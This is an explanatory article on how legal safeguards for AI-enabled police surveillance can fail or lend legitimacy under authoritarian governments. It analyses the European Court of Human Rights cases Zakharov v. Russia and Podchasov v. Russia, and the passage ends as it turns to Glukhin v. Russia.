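# How AI safeguards designed for democracies can legitimise authoritarian surveillance

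## What safeguards are meant to do and how they can fail

Police forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to recognise faces, read number plates and sort intercepted messages on a scale that once would have needed more officers than any state could pay. The same tools can find a kidnapper or the organiser of a protest. Democracies therefore apply safeguards, meaning rules or bodies, such as warrant requirements, audit requirements and regulators, that keep a state power within limits.

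Authoritarian states, where elections cannot in practice remove the rulers and independent courts cannot restrain them, often have such rules too. So do hybrid regimes, which hold contested elections while the government substantially controls the courts, media or regulators. Russian law, for instance, requires a judge's approval for a wiretap. Critics suspect that safeguards under such governments exist only on paper. Some also argue that the written rules do harm, because a foreign court or camera supplier that sees a warrant requirement may accept a system it would otherwise have refused. People tend to treat these two claims as one, but there is much less evidence for the claim about harm.

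The word "authoritarian" can also describe a practice. The *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in October 2026, applies the term to any state's use of technology, whether or not the state is elected, that results in any one of four things: a systematic undermining of democratic principles, an erosion of the rule of law, significant social and political control, or the normalisation of surveillance. A democracy could therefore qualify just by getting its citizens used to cameras. This breadth suits a campaign against the technology, but studying whether a safeguard works differently under different governments requires distinguishing the regime from the practice.

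### Five safeguards and one face search

Suppose someone smashes a bank window during a demonstration, and a detective has a blurred photograph of him. The detective wants to use police software that can compare the photograph with recordings from several thousand street cameras.

Prior authorisation means that officials must get approval from a judge or another body before they begin. The detective has to write down what the crime was, why this photograph matters, and which cameras and hours he wants. This requirement should stop searches unrelated to a crime, such as an officer checking who stood next to the speaker or where his former wife spends her evenings.

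The judge then usually applies the proportionality test, asking whether the measure's benefit justifies its harm to rights and whether a milder measure would do. A broken window is a fairly small crime, the recordings show thousands of people who did nothing except protest, and the bank probably has its own camera. A judge who takes the test seriously might send the detective to the bank first. The search has a genuine purpose in this case, and the objection is to the harm it does to rights.

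An impact assessment comes much earlier, before the police use the system. It is a written analysis of the risks to people: how often the software picks the wrong person, whether it does so more often for some groups, how long bystanders' faces stay on the server, and who else in government could access them. It should prevent a bad purchase, or at least lead to a better design while the system is still easy to change.

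An audit checks how a system works, or how people have used it, against a stated standard. An auditor might draw two hundred searches from the log and check that each has a case number, a warrant and a match that a trained officer confirmed. Reviewing searches together can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as one police station running half of the city's searches. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, uses a definition that requires an audit to be independent, to measure its target against "articulated expectations" and to aim at accountability. A performance test alone does not meet that definition.

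The last of the five is a review body, such as a commissioner, a tribunal or a parliamentary committee, which checks surveillance while it runs or afterwards. It might hear the complaint of a man whom the software wrongly placed at the bank, and order the police to delete his record. It should also notice drift, such as when a system that the city bought to solve robberies is identifying people at vigils two years later. Review bodies differ considerably in their power to act on such a discovery, and some can only make recommendations.

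### The three-part test of Article 8

In Europe, these questions fall under a common rule, Article 8 of the *European Convention on Human Rights*, which gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence, and states when a public authority may interfere with it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the states that have joined the Convention. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, its 2021 judgment on British interception, the Court divided the exception allowing interference into three requirements. It used the same words in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided the same day.

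The interference must have a basis in domestic law, not just in settled police habit, and that law must itself be compatible with the rule of law. People must be able to find the law and foresee from it when the state may watch them. A statute that lets police "use technical means" would give the people at the demonstration little idea that a camera search was possible.

The interference must also pursue a legitimate aim. Article 8 lists national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of health, morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. These aims are broad enough to cover almost any police request. The broken window falls under crime, and a search for the organisers of the demonstration could fall under disorder.

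The outcome therefore depends mostly on the remaining requirement, that the interference be "necessary in a democratic society". The Court takes this to mean that the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate, which raises the judge's question about the bank's own camera again.

A government with an obedient parliament can meet the requirement of a legal basis within weeks by passing a detailed, public statute that includes a warrant procedure. Officials may still not follow that procedure in practice, and the Russian wiretap case depended partly on whether they did.

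### What the safeguards take for granted

Each safeguard depends on institutions that don't appear in the statute. A warrant requirement, for example, works only if judges can refuse police requests without risking their careers. Formal independence from the government may not be enough to protect them. *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes* (Moustafa, 2014), a review of the research, describes how the executive in Pinochet's Chile had no need to pressure judges, because the Supreme Court controlled promotions and senior judges disciplined juniors who departed from a narrow view of their role.

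If no newspaper will print an audit's finding about the busy police station and no opposition party can raise it in parliament, the police face no consequences. An impact assessment needs somebody outside the ministry who can object before the ministry signs the contract. A review body that acts on complaints needs people who suspect that the police have searched for them, can find a lawyer, and are not too frightened to sue. When surveillance is secret, people have little reason to suspect a search.

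The proportionality test tacitly assumes that whoever applies it gives some weight to protest. A judge who regards every demonstration as a threat can follow each step correctly and still rule for the detective every time.

For this reason, a list of institutions is a poor guide. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele coined the term "checklist" for the habit of judging a constitution one institution at a time. *beyond comparative constitutionalism* (2021), a commentary on how autocrats use constitutional law, argues that lawyers should look at how each norm works as part of a legal system. It also recommends "red teaming", a computer security practice in which people attack their own system to find its weak points. For the face search, a red team would ask which safeguards an interior minister must defeat to search for the organisers. A minister who also decides which judges are promoted may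 have to defeat only one.

### Absent, exempted or unenforced

Police can run facial recognition searches without an effective outside check, whether or not the law requires a warrant. One city may have no law requiring approval. Another may require a warrant but exempt operations that concern public order. In a third, every search may have a warrant because the duty judge signs them all without reading them.

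Someone the police are searching for may notice no difference between one kind of safeguard failure and another, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to describe or repair the system. A lawyer can discover by reading the statute that a safeguard is absent or that it has a security exemption (a clause that frees police, military or intelligence bodies from rules that bind others). Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has such an exemption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries, notes that the law's limits on handling, keeping and transferring such data do not apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement work.

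Discovering that a judge approves requests without reading them requires access to the records, and the governments with the most to hide about enforcement are also the least likely to release them. Gaps in the law and failures of enforcement also need different repairs. A legislature can add a missing rule or remove an exemption, but where the judge is compliant, a stricter statute might only add a second signature to requests that still go unread.

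Sania and colleagues call this last condition a symbolic safeguard, an accountability process that remains in place without "genuine or meaningful enforcement". They treat the Russian exemption separately, as an erosion of accountability. The distinction is useful because police covered by an exemption are obeying the law when they search without a warrant, whereas under a symbolic safeguard police and judges carry out the law's procedures without applying the law itself.

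### Emptiness and legitimation

A symbolic safeguard is usually defined as one that is not enforced, *so that* it legitimises the system instead of constraining it. Legitimation here means gaining acceptance for a power from courts, citizens, suppliers or other states. Sania and colleagues also include this effect, writing that the presence of such safeguards "serves to legitimize deployments rather than constrain". The definition combines two claims, that officials do not enforce the safeguard and that an audience accepts the power because of it, and proving one does not prove the other.

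Showing that a safeguard is empty requires evidence of what it failed to stop. The approval rate, the share of requests that an authorising body grants, is weak evidence on its own, though people often cite it. A rate of 99 per cent could mean that the judge approves requests without reading them, or that police drop bad requests beforehand because they know the judge will read them all. Better evidence would include the reasons given in decisions, how many requests the judge sends back for more detail, whether police also search without asking, and what happens to officers who do. The outcome of a plainly improper request would be stronger evidence still.

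Averages can also hide how a court handles the few cases the government most needs to win. Moustafa reports that Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court issued dozens of rulings that reined in the executive, yet never ruled on challenges to the emergency laws or to the trial of civilians in military courts, both of which Mubarak relied on to control the opposition. A count of the court's rulings would have made it look assertive and missed this gap. Assessing surveillance safeguards therefore means looking at requests about journalists and opponents separately from requests about car thieves.

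Showing that a safeguard legitimised surveillance requires different evidence, namely that an identifiable audience knew of the safeguard and accepted the surveillance at least partly because of it. A court judgment would count if it upheld a camera network and cited the warrant procedure as a reason, and so would a supplier's internal memo approving a sale on the same ground. A survey would also count if researchers mentioned the review body to half of the respondents and found that this half approved of the surveillance more than the other half did. Acceptance alone is not enough, because the audience may have had other reasons, such as trade or fear of crime.

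A government's praise for its safeguards shows only that it is trying to persuade people. When Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972, he arrested opponents and banned parties, but he left the Supreme Court open and assured the public that the judiciary would keep working as before. Moustafa infers that Marcos felt compelled to provide legal cover. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many Filipinos the assurance convinced.

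There is also reason to doubt that the two halves of the definition are compatible. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that law can serve as ideology only if it shows some real independence from manipulation; otherwise it "will mask nothing, legitimize nothing". Ginsburg and Moustafa, in *Introduction: The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* (2008), accept this and conclude that courts which legitimise a regime must rule against it at least occasionally. If so, the judge with the unread pile would not persuade people who have dealt with him. A persuasive safeguard would constrain the regime in ordinary cases and give way in political ones.

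Franco's Spain had a similar arrangement. Ginsburg and Moustafa cite a study by the sociologist José Juan Toharia, who found that ordinary judges were fairly independent of the executive in their selection, promotion and tenure, while special tribunals handled the sensitive cases. The ordinary courts' independence let the regime claim to be subject to the rule of law. In the terms used above, this was closer to an exemption than to an unenforced rule, but on Toharia's account it still legitimised the regime.

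### Why an authoritarian government would want safeguards

Few scholars have studied why authoritarian governments adopt audits or impact assessments for AI, so the explanations come mostly from the much older research on courts. Ginsburg and Moustafa list five uses that authoritarian rulers have for courts: to control opponents, claim legal legitimacy, discipline officials and hold the ruling group together, reassure investors, and hand unpopular decisions to judges. They regard these uses as complementary and expect them mainly in secure regimes, since a ruler who may soon lose power has little reason to invest in institutions.

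Governments sometimes seek legitimacy abroad. In the late nineteenth century, Western powers justified unequal treaties with Japan by calling its legal system barbaric, and Japan's rulers put law at the centre of their reforms, though they relied on it much less in running the economy. The authoritarian governments of postwar South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, maintained an appearance of constitutional rule with courts that were relatively autonomous within a narrow area.

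In *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, Dixon and Landau (2021) describe a more recent version, in which would-be authoritarians use a norm from liberal democracy to inspire or justify a change that damages democracy's "minimum core": free and fair multi-party elections, political rights for all, and the checks that protect both. The borrowing may be superficial or selective, ignore context, or work against the norm's purpose. In Latin America, for example, governments removed presidential term limits by arguing that unlimited re-election is a human right. Dixon and Landau think the practice has spread because open attacks on democracy have become riskier, as other states impose sanctions and citizens have grown used to having rights.

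Dixon and Landau's account of the audience is in tension with Thompson's. They say the international community too often looks at form over substance, so it could accept even a hollow institution as genuine. The two views may be compatible, because people who live under a court learn how it behaves, while a foreign ministry may have little more than the statute to judge by. But Dixon and Landau add that domestic audiences can also be too quick to trust the form.

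Dixon and Landau offer less evidence that borrowed forms persuade anyone than that regimes borrow them. They note that the European Union was slow to sanction Hungary and Poland, and that Rwanda's president Paul Kagame became chair of a United Nations advisory group despite his authoritarian tendencies. These cases show that regimes with borrowed forms were accepted, but not that the forms caused the acceptance. The constitutional scholars Sanford Levinson and Mark Tushnet object that the definition of "abuse" includes legitimate if ambitious reform, and Levinson doubts that a neutral definition of opportunism exists. Dixon and Landau mainly use the stronger sense of "abuse", which requires the borrower to act knowingly or intentionally, and intent is hard to prove from outside.

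Safeguards can also become empty formalities without anyone intending it. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditors had come to check an organisation's paperwork and internal controls more than its actual work, and that audits reassured people whether or not anything improved. Writers on AI call a version of this "audit washing", where an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* adds that a loose standard can be enough to cause it, and cites research on New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit may comply without fully assessing bias.

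Audits can still produce accountability. Power (2019) himself concluded, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that some led to the intended accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the British data protection regulator, which fined TikTok over its use of children's data. The regulator could do this only because it had the power to impose fines. An authoritarian government that wants the comfort that audits provide, without the risk of fines, can adopt audits without giving a regulator that power.

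A rival explanation, which requires no outside audience, is that safeguards help rulers find out what their own officials are doing. Rulers find this difficult, and authoritarian rulers more than most, because they have suppressed the newspapers and pressure groups that would have told them. The political scientist Martin Shapiro observed that a right of appeal gives those at the top information about their subordinates. Moustafa describes China's administrative courts in these terms. From 1988 the government set up 1,400 of them to hear complaints against local officials, and according to the legal scholar Randall Peerenboom, plaintiffs won 40 per cent of their cases in whole or in part. Other researchers found that courts had too little autonomy and that officials did not carry out some rulings, but the win rate is hard to explain if the courts were purely for show. The law let citizens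 challenge decisions about their person and property, but not about freedom of speech, assembly or association.

In the face search example, the ministry may inspect the search log in earnest and dismiss an officer who looked up his former wife or sold a match to a private detective, which gives citizens some protection. But the log does not protect the organiser of the demonstration if the ministry itself ordered the search. Evidence that a safeguard binds junior officers is therefore weak evidence that it binds the people who command them. A government that mainly wants to control its officials would probably inspect often and publicise little, while one that wants approval would probably do the reverse, though a government could want both.

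Either use carries a risk for the ruler, since a court independent enough to be useful may use that independence against the ruler. Egypt gave its Supreme Constitutional Court an autonomous appointment process and the power of judicial review to reassure investors that their property was safe. Within a decade the court was often ruling against the government and slowly widening political rights. Activists also brought cases there that they knew they would lose, to show the public that the regime's conduct didn't match its talk of the rule of law. After about two decades the government moved to curb the court's independence.

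## Russian wiretap warrants: Roman Zakharov v. Russia

Roman Zakharov edited an aviation magazine in St Petersburg and chaired the local branch of the Glasnost Defence Foundation, which monitors press freedom and helps journalists in court. In December 2003 he sued three mobile phone operators. He argued that they had installed equipment that let the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, listen to any call without a judge's approval, and he asked the court to order its removal.

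In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights describes two warrants that Zakharov offered as evidence. A judge signed one on 8 October 2002 to authorise tapping several people's phones during four short periods in 2001, the last of which had ended almost a year earlier. The other, from 18 July 2003, covered a period that had begun in April. Zakharov argued that if judges could approve taps retroactively, law-enforcement agencies must be able to start them without a judge's approval. The St Petersburg courts refused to consider the warrants because they concerned other people, and dismissed his claim because he couldn't prove that anyone had tapped his own phone.

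Zakharov applied to the European Court of Human Rights in October 2006. On 4 December 2015 the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the Court's most important cases, held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 8. It awarded him €40,000 for his costs but no damages.

### What Russian law contained

Russian law gave Zakharov considerable protection on paper. The constitution lets the state restrict the privacy of phone calls only with a court order. Two statutes set out the procedure. The Code of Criminal Procedure applies to taps within a criminal case, while the Operational-Search Activities Act of 1995 also applies outside one, for instance when an agency wants information about a threat to national, military, economic or ecological security.

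Under both statutes an official had to submit a reasoned request to a judge, who had to give reasons for granting or refusing it. An approval normally lasted at most six months, and the judge had to re-examine the material before extending it. In criminal matters the offence had to carry a maximum sentence of more than three years. The Code also required each request to state the person, the criminal case, the grounds, the duration and the agency that would listen. In an emergency the police could begin without a judge's approval, but they had to inform a judge within 24 hours and stop after 48 hours if they had not received approval.

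The agencies also had to seal the recordings, keep them where no unauthorised person could hear or copy them, and destroy them after six months unless the target faced charges. Courts could not use evidence from an unlawful tap, and an official who listened unlawfully could go to prison. Prosecutors could inspect the agencies' files and order officials to correct breaches, and they had to report to the Prosecutor General every six months.

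Russia's Constitutional Court read further duties into the 1995 Act in decisions between 1998 and 2008. A judge should approve a tap only if persuaded that it was lawful, necessary and justified. The agency had to prove the need for it, and the warrant had to give specific grounds for suspecting the person.

The Strasbourg Court accepted that the taps had a basis in domestic law and pursued legitimate aims. It found the rules on storage and on renewing warrants clear, and called the requirement of a court order "an important safeguard". But it also found gaps in the law. Police could tap phones over offences as minor as pickpocketing, and could tap people who merely "may have information" about an offence, a phrase that neither the statutes nor the courts had clarified. The 1995 Act did not define the security threats that justified a tap, which left the authorities "an almost unlimited degree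 of discretion". A good judge might have narrowed these terms case by case, so much depended on how judges handled the requests.

### Listening without showing a warrant

Zakharov objected to equipment that is part of SORM, a Russian abbreviation for the technical facilities used in operational-search activities. Order no. 70, issued by the state communications committee in 1999, set out how SORM works on mobile networks. The operator installs interception equipment and connects it to a remote terminal that the security service or the police control. The operator supplies a password giving full access, and the terminal then changes it, which shuts out unauthorised people. When an officer at the terminal selects a subscriber, the equipment must begin intercepting within thirty seconds.

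The officer can choose "total interception", which delivers the content of calls and messages as they happen, or "statistical monitoring", which delivers only data about them, such as the number dialled, the length of the call and the phone's location. A separate government order of 2005 also required operators to keep subscriber and traffic records for three years and give the agencies constant remote access to them.

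Nobody outside the agency needs to see a warrant at any point in this process. The Court regarded the duty to show the phone company a warrant as an important safeguard, because it ensures that officials obtain approval for every tap. Where that duty exists, an officer without a warrant has to persuade an engineer at the company to break the law, whereas the Russian officer only had to type a command. The Court concluded that the agencies had the technical means to bypass the judges, and that such a system was "particularly prone to abuse".

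Russians had tried to close this gap. A ministerial order of July 2000 stated that operators need not be told of taps or shown warrants, and a man identified as Mr N. challenged it. The Supreme Court found the provision unlawful that September, and the ministry repealed it a month later. But in 2006 the ministry wrote to Civilian Control, an NGO, that the repeal did not mean anyone had to inform the operators or give them a copy of a warrant. When the Moscow City Council discussed a proposal to require this in 2008, FSB and interior ministry representatives replied that warrants were classified, and the proposal failed. The agencies went on tapping phones as before. In Strasbourg, the Russian government later cited Mr N.'s victory as evidence that citizens could challenge the rules successfully.

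### What the judges examined

To decide whether prior authorisation works, the Court considers who approves the wiretap, what they can review, and what the approval must contain. A non-judicial authority can give approval if it is sufficiently independent of the executive. Whoever gives approval must be able to verify that facts support a reasonable suspicion against the person and that the wiretap is proportionate. The approval must identify a specific person or a single set of premises.

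Russia met the requirement of an independent authority by having courts authorise wiretaps, but the 1995 Act barred agencies from giving judges material about undercover agents, informers, or the organisation and tactics of an operation. Suspicion often rests on an informer's word, so a judge who cannot ask about the informer has little to assess. The government said it had to protect its sources, but the Court answered that there were ways to protect them while still giving the individual "a substantial measure of procedural justice".

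Judges could ask for other supporting material, but the best evidence that they didn't is a set of notes submitted by Zakharov. In them, three district courts, in the Tambov and Tula regions and in Dagestan, summarised their own practice between 2010 and 2013. One court received no supporting material with requests, another sometimes received it, and the third always did. None of them had ever asked for more, even to confirm that a phone number belonged to the person named. All three accepted a request as sufficiently reasoned if it mentioned that the kind of information listed in the Act existed. An officer could apparently satisfy them by writing that he had information about a crime, without saying what it was.

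One of these courts had never refused a request. The others had refused some, for reasons such as a missing signature from an authorised official, inadequate reasoning, or an offence for which the law did not allow a tap. Two of the courts approved the interception of all phone calls in the area of a crime without naming a person or number, and one did not state how long its approvals lasted. The government maintained that in practice each approval specified the person, number, grounds and period, and that approvals without a named person or number were exceptional.

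Three courts are a small sample for a country as large as Russia. But they had little reason to make their own practice look worse than it was, and their accounts are far more informative than the statute's wording.

The Constitutional Court's demanding instructions should have prevented this, but ordinary judges had no explicit duty to follow them. Russian law explicitly bound other courts to follow the Constitutional Court's interpretation of a statute only when it appeared in a judgment, and the instructions on wiretaps all appeared in "decisions" declining to review the Act. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, but the government benefited from it, quoting the decisions in Strasbourg as evidence that Russian judges examined requests "carefully and thoroughly".

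The emergency procedure had a similar weakness. A judge who learned of an emergency tap could decide only whether it could continue beyond 48 hours. The judge could not rule on whether there had been an emergency, or order the police to destroy what they had already recorded. For security threats, the Act did not require the danger to be immediate.

### Six hundred thousand requests a year

Zakharov also gave the Court the Russian Supreme Court's statistics for requests under the two statutes. Added together, they come to the following totals.

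| Year | Requests | Granted | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009 | 379,049 | 375,728 | 3,321 | 99.1% |
| 2010 | 424,509 | 413,635 | 10,874 | 97.4% |
| 2011 | 474,177 | 466,152 | 8,025 | 98.3% |
| 2012 | 539,837 | 529,495 | 10,342 | 98.1% |
| 2013 | 609,983 | 594,194 | 15,789 | 97.4% |

Approvals rose by 58 per cent in this period, although Zakharov argued that they had almost doubled. Approvals under the 1995 Act alone grew faster, but still by only 69 per cent. The figures are for requests rather than people, and a long investigation could need several requests.

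He also argued that such high approval rates proved that judges did not scrutinise requests. Approval rates alone cannot prove this, and the almost fivefold growth in annual refusals is some evidence against it. Judges also refused 6.1 per cent of requests under the Code in 2013, compared with 1.0 per cent under the 1995 Act. The Code's longer list of required details may have given them more grounds for refusal, but the gap could have other causes, since the two statutes covered different kinds of investigation.

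In paragraph 263 of the judgment, the Court read the percentages together with the district courts' notes and concluded that in everyday practice Russian courts did not check for reasonable suspicion or apply the tests of necessity and proportionality. The notes also make the approval rate much easier to interpret, because if judges never ask for evidence and mostly reject requests for defects visible on the form, even 15,789 refusals in a year could be due mainly to bad paperwork.

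The statistics include only the taps for which an agency asked permission. SORM allowed the agencies to listen without asking, and nobody could count how often they did.

### Supervision without a log

Nobody could count these taps because Order no. 70 prohibited the equipment from recording information about interceptions, so an auditor had no list to compare with the warrants. The Court held that this ban, combined with direct access, left every supervisor unable to detect unlawful interceptions.

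The Court still received some evidence of such taps. Zakharov submitted transcripts of politicians' private calls that had appeared on the internet, and news reports about senior officers in a police technical department whom prosecutors suspected of tapping politicians and businessmen for bribes from their rivals. Witnesses said that anyone could buy a transcript from the police. The Court took this as a sign of "arbitrary and abusive surveillance practices". The prosecutions show that the state sometimes acted against officers suspected of tapping phones for bribes, but they don't show that it would have acted against officers who tapped a politician on orders.

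The Court separately considered the supervision of taps that did have a warrant. It requires the supervisor to be independent of the people doing the surveillance and to have enough power and competence for "effective and continuous control". It also considers whether the supervisor can see all relevant documents, what it can do about a breach, and whether the public can scrutinise its work.

The judge who approved a tap could not supervise it, because the law gave the judge no information about the results and no power to check whether the agency had kept within the warrant. The president, parliament and government had a general duty of supervision, but no published rules set out how they should carry it out, which left prosecutors as the only remaining candidates for the role.

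The prosecutors' independence was doubtful. The Prosecutor General appointed them after consulting regional executives, and the office that approved an investigator's request for a tap also supervised the tapping. A prosecutor who found a serious fault might therefore be criticising a colleague's approval or weakening a case that the office meant to bring to trial. The government replied that prosecutors could not submit requests themselves or give investigators instructions, but they still had a conflict of interest because they approved the requests.

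Prosecutors also had no authority to examine information about the security services' undercover agents, tactics and methods. They could inspect FSB taps in counter-intelligence cases only after an individual complained, which was unlikely because the law did not require anyone to tell people they had been tapped. When prosecutors found a breach, they could order officials to correct it, but no specific rule required agencies to destroy recordings they had obtained unlawfully.

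The prosecutors' six-monthly reports were confidential. They gave the number of inspections and breaches for all kinds of covert operation combined, so even a reader with access could not tell how many concerned wiretaps. They did not describe the breaches or any action taken in response.

The Court said it was the government's job to answer these criticisms with examples, but the government submitted no inspection report and no prosecutor's order to stop an unlawful tap. Zakharov cited a case from January 2007, when Civilian Control asked the Prosecutor General's office to check whether the ministry's interception orders complied with federal law. According to the Court, an official from the office telephoned Civilian Control the following month to ask for copies of the unpublished attachments to Order no. 70, because prosecutors had been unable to get them from the ministry. In April the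 office declined to carry out the inspection.

### People who never find out

If the judge and the supervisor both fail, the person whose phone was tapped might still challenge the tap in court afterwards. The Court does not require states to notify everyone, since an investigation can continue for years after a tap ends, and a notice might expose agents or methods. But a state should inform people once it can do so without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. Alternatively, it can let anyone who suspects a tap complain to a tribunal without having to prove it. The Court had accepted such a system in Britain in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* in 2010.

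Russia offered neither route. People could ask for information about a tap only if they already knew the facts of it, and only if they had not been charged or the charges had been dropped on certain grounds. Even then, the agency could withhold state secrets, which included its methods, the officials involved and the data they had collected. A claim for compensation also required proof that the tap had taken place.

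To show that the courts helped people, the government gave the European Court of Human Rights a collection of Russian rulings. Nearly all of those concerning unlawful police measures involved searches and seizures, which people tend to notice. One, from December 2013, awarded a woman compensation for an unlawful wiretap that she had learned of through criminal proceedings against her. The government also described Supreme Court rulings that found a tap on an office phone unlawful because no judge had authorised it, and that excluded recordings police had made under the emergency procedure without a judge ever approving them.

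These rulings are the clearest evidence that the warrant requirement stopped anything. They also suggest that it had force in criminal trials, where a defence lawyer could see the recordings and ask for the warrant. Zakharov argued that agencies needed a warrant only if they wanted to use a recording as evidence. If he was right, a suspected burglar could have more practical protection than a journalist whose sources the FSB wanted to identify, because the state had to present its evidence against the burglar in court.

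### Safeguards as a defence

Russia argued before the European Court of Human Rights that its safeguards made the wiretapping lawful and should also prevent Zakharov from bringing the complaint.

The Court normally hears complaints only from people whom a measure has directly affected, which is hard to show when the measure is secret. Since *Klass and Others v. Germany* in 1978, the Court had dealt with this problem in two ways. In some cases it asked applicants to show a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services held information about them. In others it accepted that the mere existence of a law allowing secret surveillance affected everyone who used a telephone.

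The government argued for the stricter approach, under which Zakharov had to show that his phone had probably been tapped. It said there was no likelihood of this, because he was not suspected of a crime and being an editor-in-chief was no ground for a tap under Russian law. It acknowledged that the Court had dropped the requirement in a 2007 case against Bulgaria, but said this was because Bulgaria had no safeguards against unlawful interception, whereas Russian law provided "adequate and sufficient safeguards". Zakharov could hardly have proved that a tap was likely, since Russia told nobody about taps and kept no log of them.

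If the Court had accepted the existence of these rules as enough, Zakharov would have lost without any examination of whether they worked. A symbolic safeguard would then have protected the surveillance system from review by an international court, which is a more concrete benefit to the state than a better reputation abroad.

Following *Kennedy*, the Court settled its approach to who can challenge a secret surveillance law. It asks whether the law could affect the applicant and whether the country provides effective remedies. If it doesn't, the applicant need not show any personal risk, because public suspicion of secret abuse is then justified and the Court needs to examine the system. If the remedies are effective, the applicant must show that their personal situation puts them at potential risk of surveillance. The Russian law covered every mobile phone user and the remedies were ineffective,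 so Zakharov could proceed without showing personal risk.

Good safeguards still help a government under this rule, but it has to show that they work. Russia relied on its warrants, supervisors and remedies to argue that the Court should not hear the case. The Court could not rule on this preliminary objection without examining those safeguards closely, so it considered the objection and the safeguards together.

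Dmitry Dedov, the Russian judge on the panel, voted with the others but objected to this method in a separate opinion. He thought the Court should decide whether a state had actually interfered with someone's rights, and leave general assessments of legislation to political bodies. He also noted that the Court had approved Germany's safeguards in *Klass* and Britain's in *Kennedy*, and that both countries had since been involved in major surveillance scandals. His approach would have left Zakharov having to prove a secret tap. But his examples raise a real difficulty, because a favourable judgment from Strasbourg can make a system look safer than it is.

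The attempt to legitimise the surveillance thus failed with the Strasbourg judges, and it did little to persuade foreign lawyers. *The ECHR on Russian Surveillance* (Wittes, 2015) quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who said the judgment found "serious and systematic faults" in the Russian framework.

Russian courts were more willing to accept the rules. The district court in St Petersburg dismissed Zakharov's claim partly on the ground that the equipment was meant to let agencies act "in accordance with the procedure prescribed by law". It treated the existence of a procedure as an answer to the complaint that agencies could bypass it. This is close to evidence that the rules helped legitimise surveillance, although the judges might have ruled for the FSB on other grounds without them.

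The phone companies are a poor example of persuasion because the law required them to install the equipment whatever they thought of the warrants. The judgment contains no evidence about the Russian public. The timing also does not suggest that Russia introduced warrants purely to impress the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. The 1995 Act came before Russia joined in 1996, although Russia had already applied.

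### Internet messages and an unexecuted judgment

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights obliges the losing state to end the violation and repair its consequences. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of member governments' representatives, checks whether it does. Its supervision of the wiretap cases had stalled well before Russia left the Council. According to the Council's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2025), the Committee last received information about the Zakharov group of cases in August 2018 and last examined them that September.

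Meanwhile, Russia applied the same design to internet messages. In 2017, it listed the messaging service Telegram as an "internet communication organiser" (van 't Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). Listed services had to store data about all communications for twelve months and their contents for six, along with the information needed to decrypt them, according to *An end to end to end encryption not so soon*, a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher. The digital rights group EFF reports that the FSB then ordered Telegram to help it decrypt messages.

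Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the matter to Strasbourg. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided on 13 February 2024, the Court again found a violation of Article 8. The Council of Europe lists three problems in the case: the retention of all users' internet communications, the security services' direct access to the stored data without adequate safeguards, and the duty to decrypt. The Court had criticised direct access in SORM more than eight years earlier. The new system went further in one respect, by requiring the service to keep everyone's messages in advance, including those of people no agency had yet shown any interest in.

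Disproportionate retention also occurs in democracies. Two days later, the Court found that Slovenia had also violated Article 8 in a case about retained communications data, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The possible next steps differ because Slovenia, unlike Russia, remains bound by the Convention.

Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September. The Court can still rule on complaints about events before then, as it did in *Podchasov*. Russia remains legally obliged to carry out the judgments, but the Council can no longer threaten it with expulsion. In March 2025 the *Zakharov* group of cases was still pending before the Committee, which had received no information about *Podchasov*.

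Expulsion cannot explain the whole failure. Russia already had more unexecuted judgments than any other state at the end of 2018, and 1,683 Russian cases were awaiting full execution according to a document from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2020). Yet Strasbourg did change Russian practice in other fields. The Council of Europe's *Main Achievements in Member States* lists 63 human rights problems in Russia that the Committee had considered resolved before the expulsion, none of which concerns the interception of communications. They include late pension payments, missing time limits for pre-trial detention and a blanket ban on voting by prisoners.

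## Facial recognition in Moscow: Glukhin v. Russia

On 12 August 2019 the Russian authorities arrested Konstantin Kotov, a political activist, and charged him with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events, a crime under Article 212.1 of the Criminal Code. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin, who lived in Moscow, took the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov. The figure's banner said, with a swear word, that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Nobody stopped Glukhin, but pictures of him appeared on a public Telegram channel.

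The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes what the police did next. By 24 August, the metro police's anti-extremism unit, which monitors the internet, had found the photographs and a video. Nothing in them showed who Glukhin was. Two days later the unit reported that it had identified him and found his home address through "operational-search activities", which it did not specify. Officers went to his home at about 10 a.m. on 30 August, but he was out. They arrested him at a metro station about an hour later. According to Glukhin, they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

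Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying anybody, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". In September a district court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop. It fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283), the maximum for the offence. The Moscow City Court upheld the conviction in October and said it was irrelevant that the demonstration was peaceful.

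### Two rules that should have helped Glukhin

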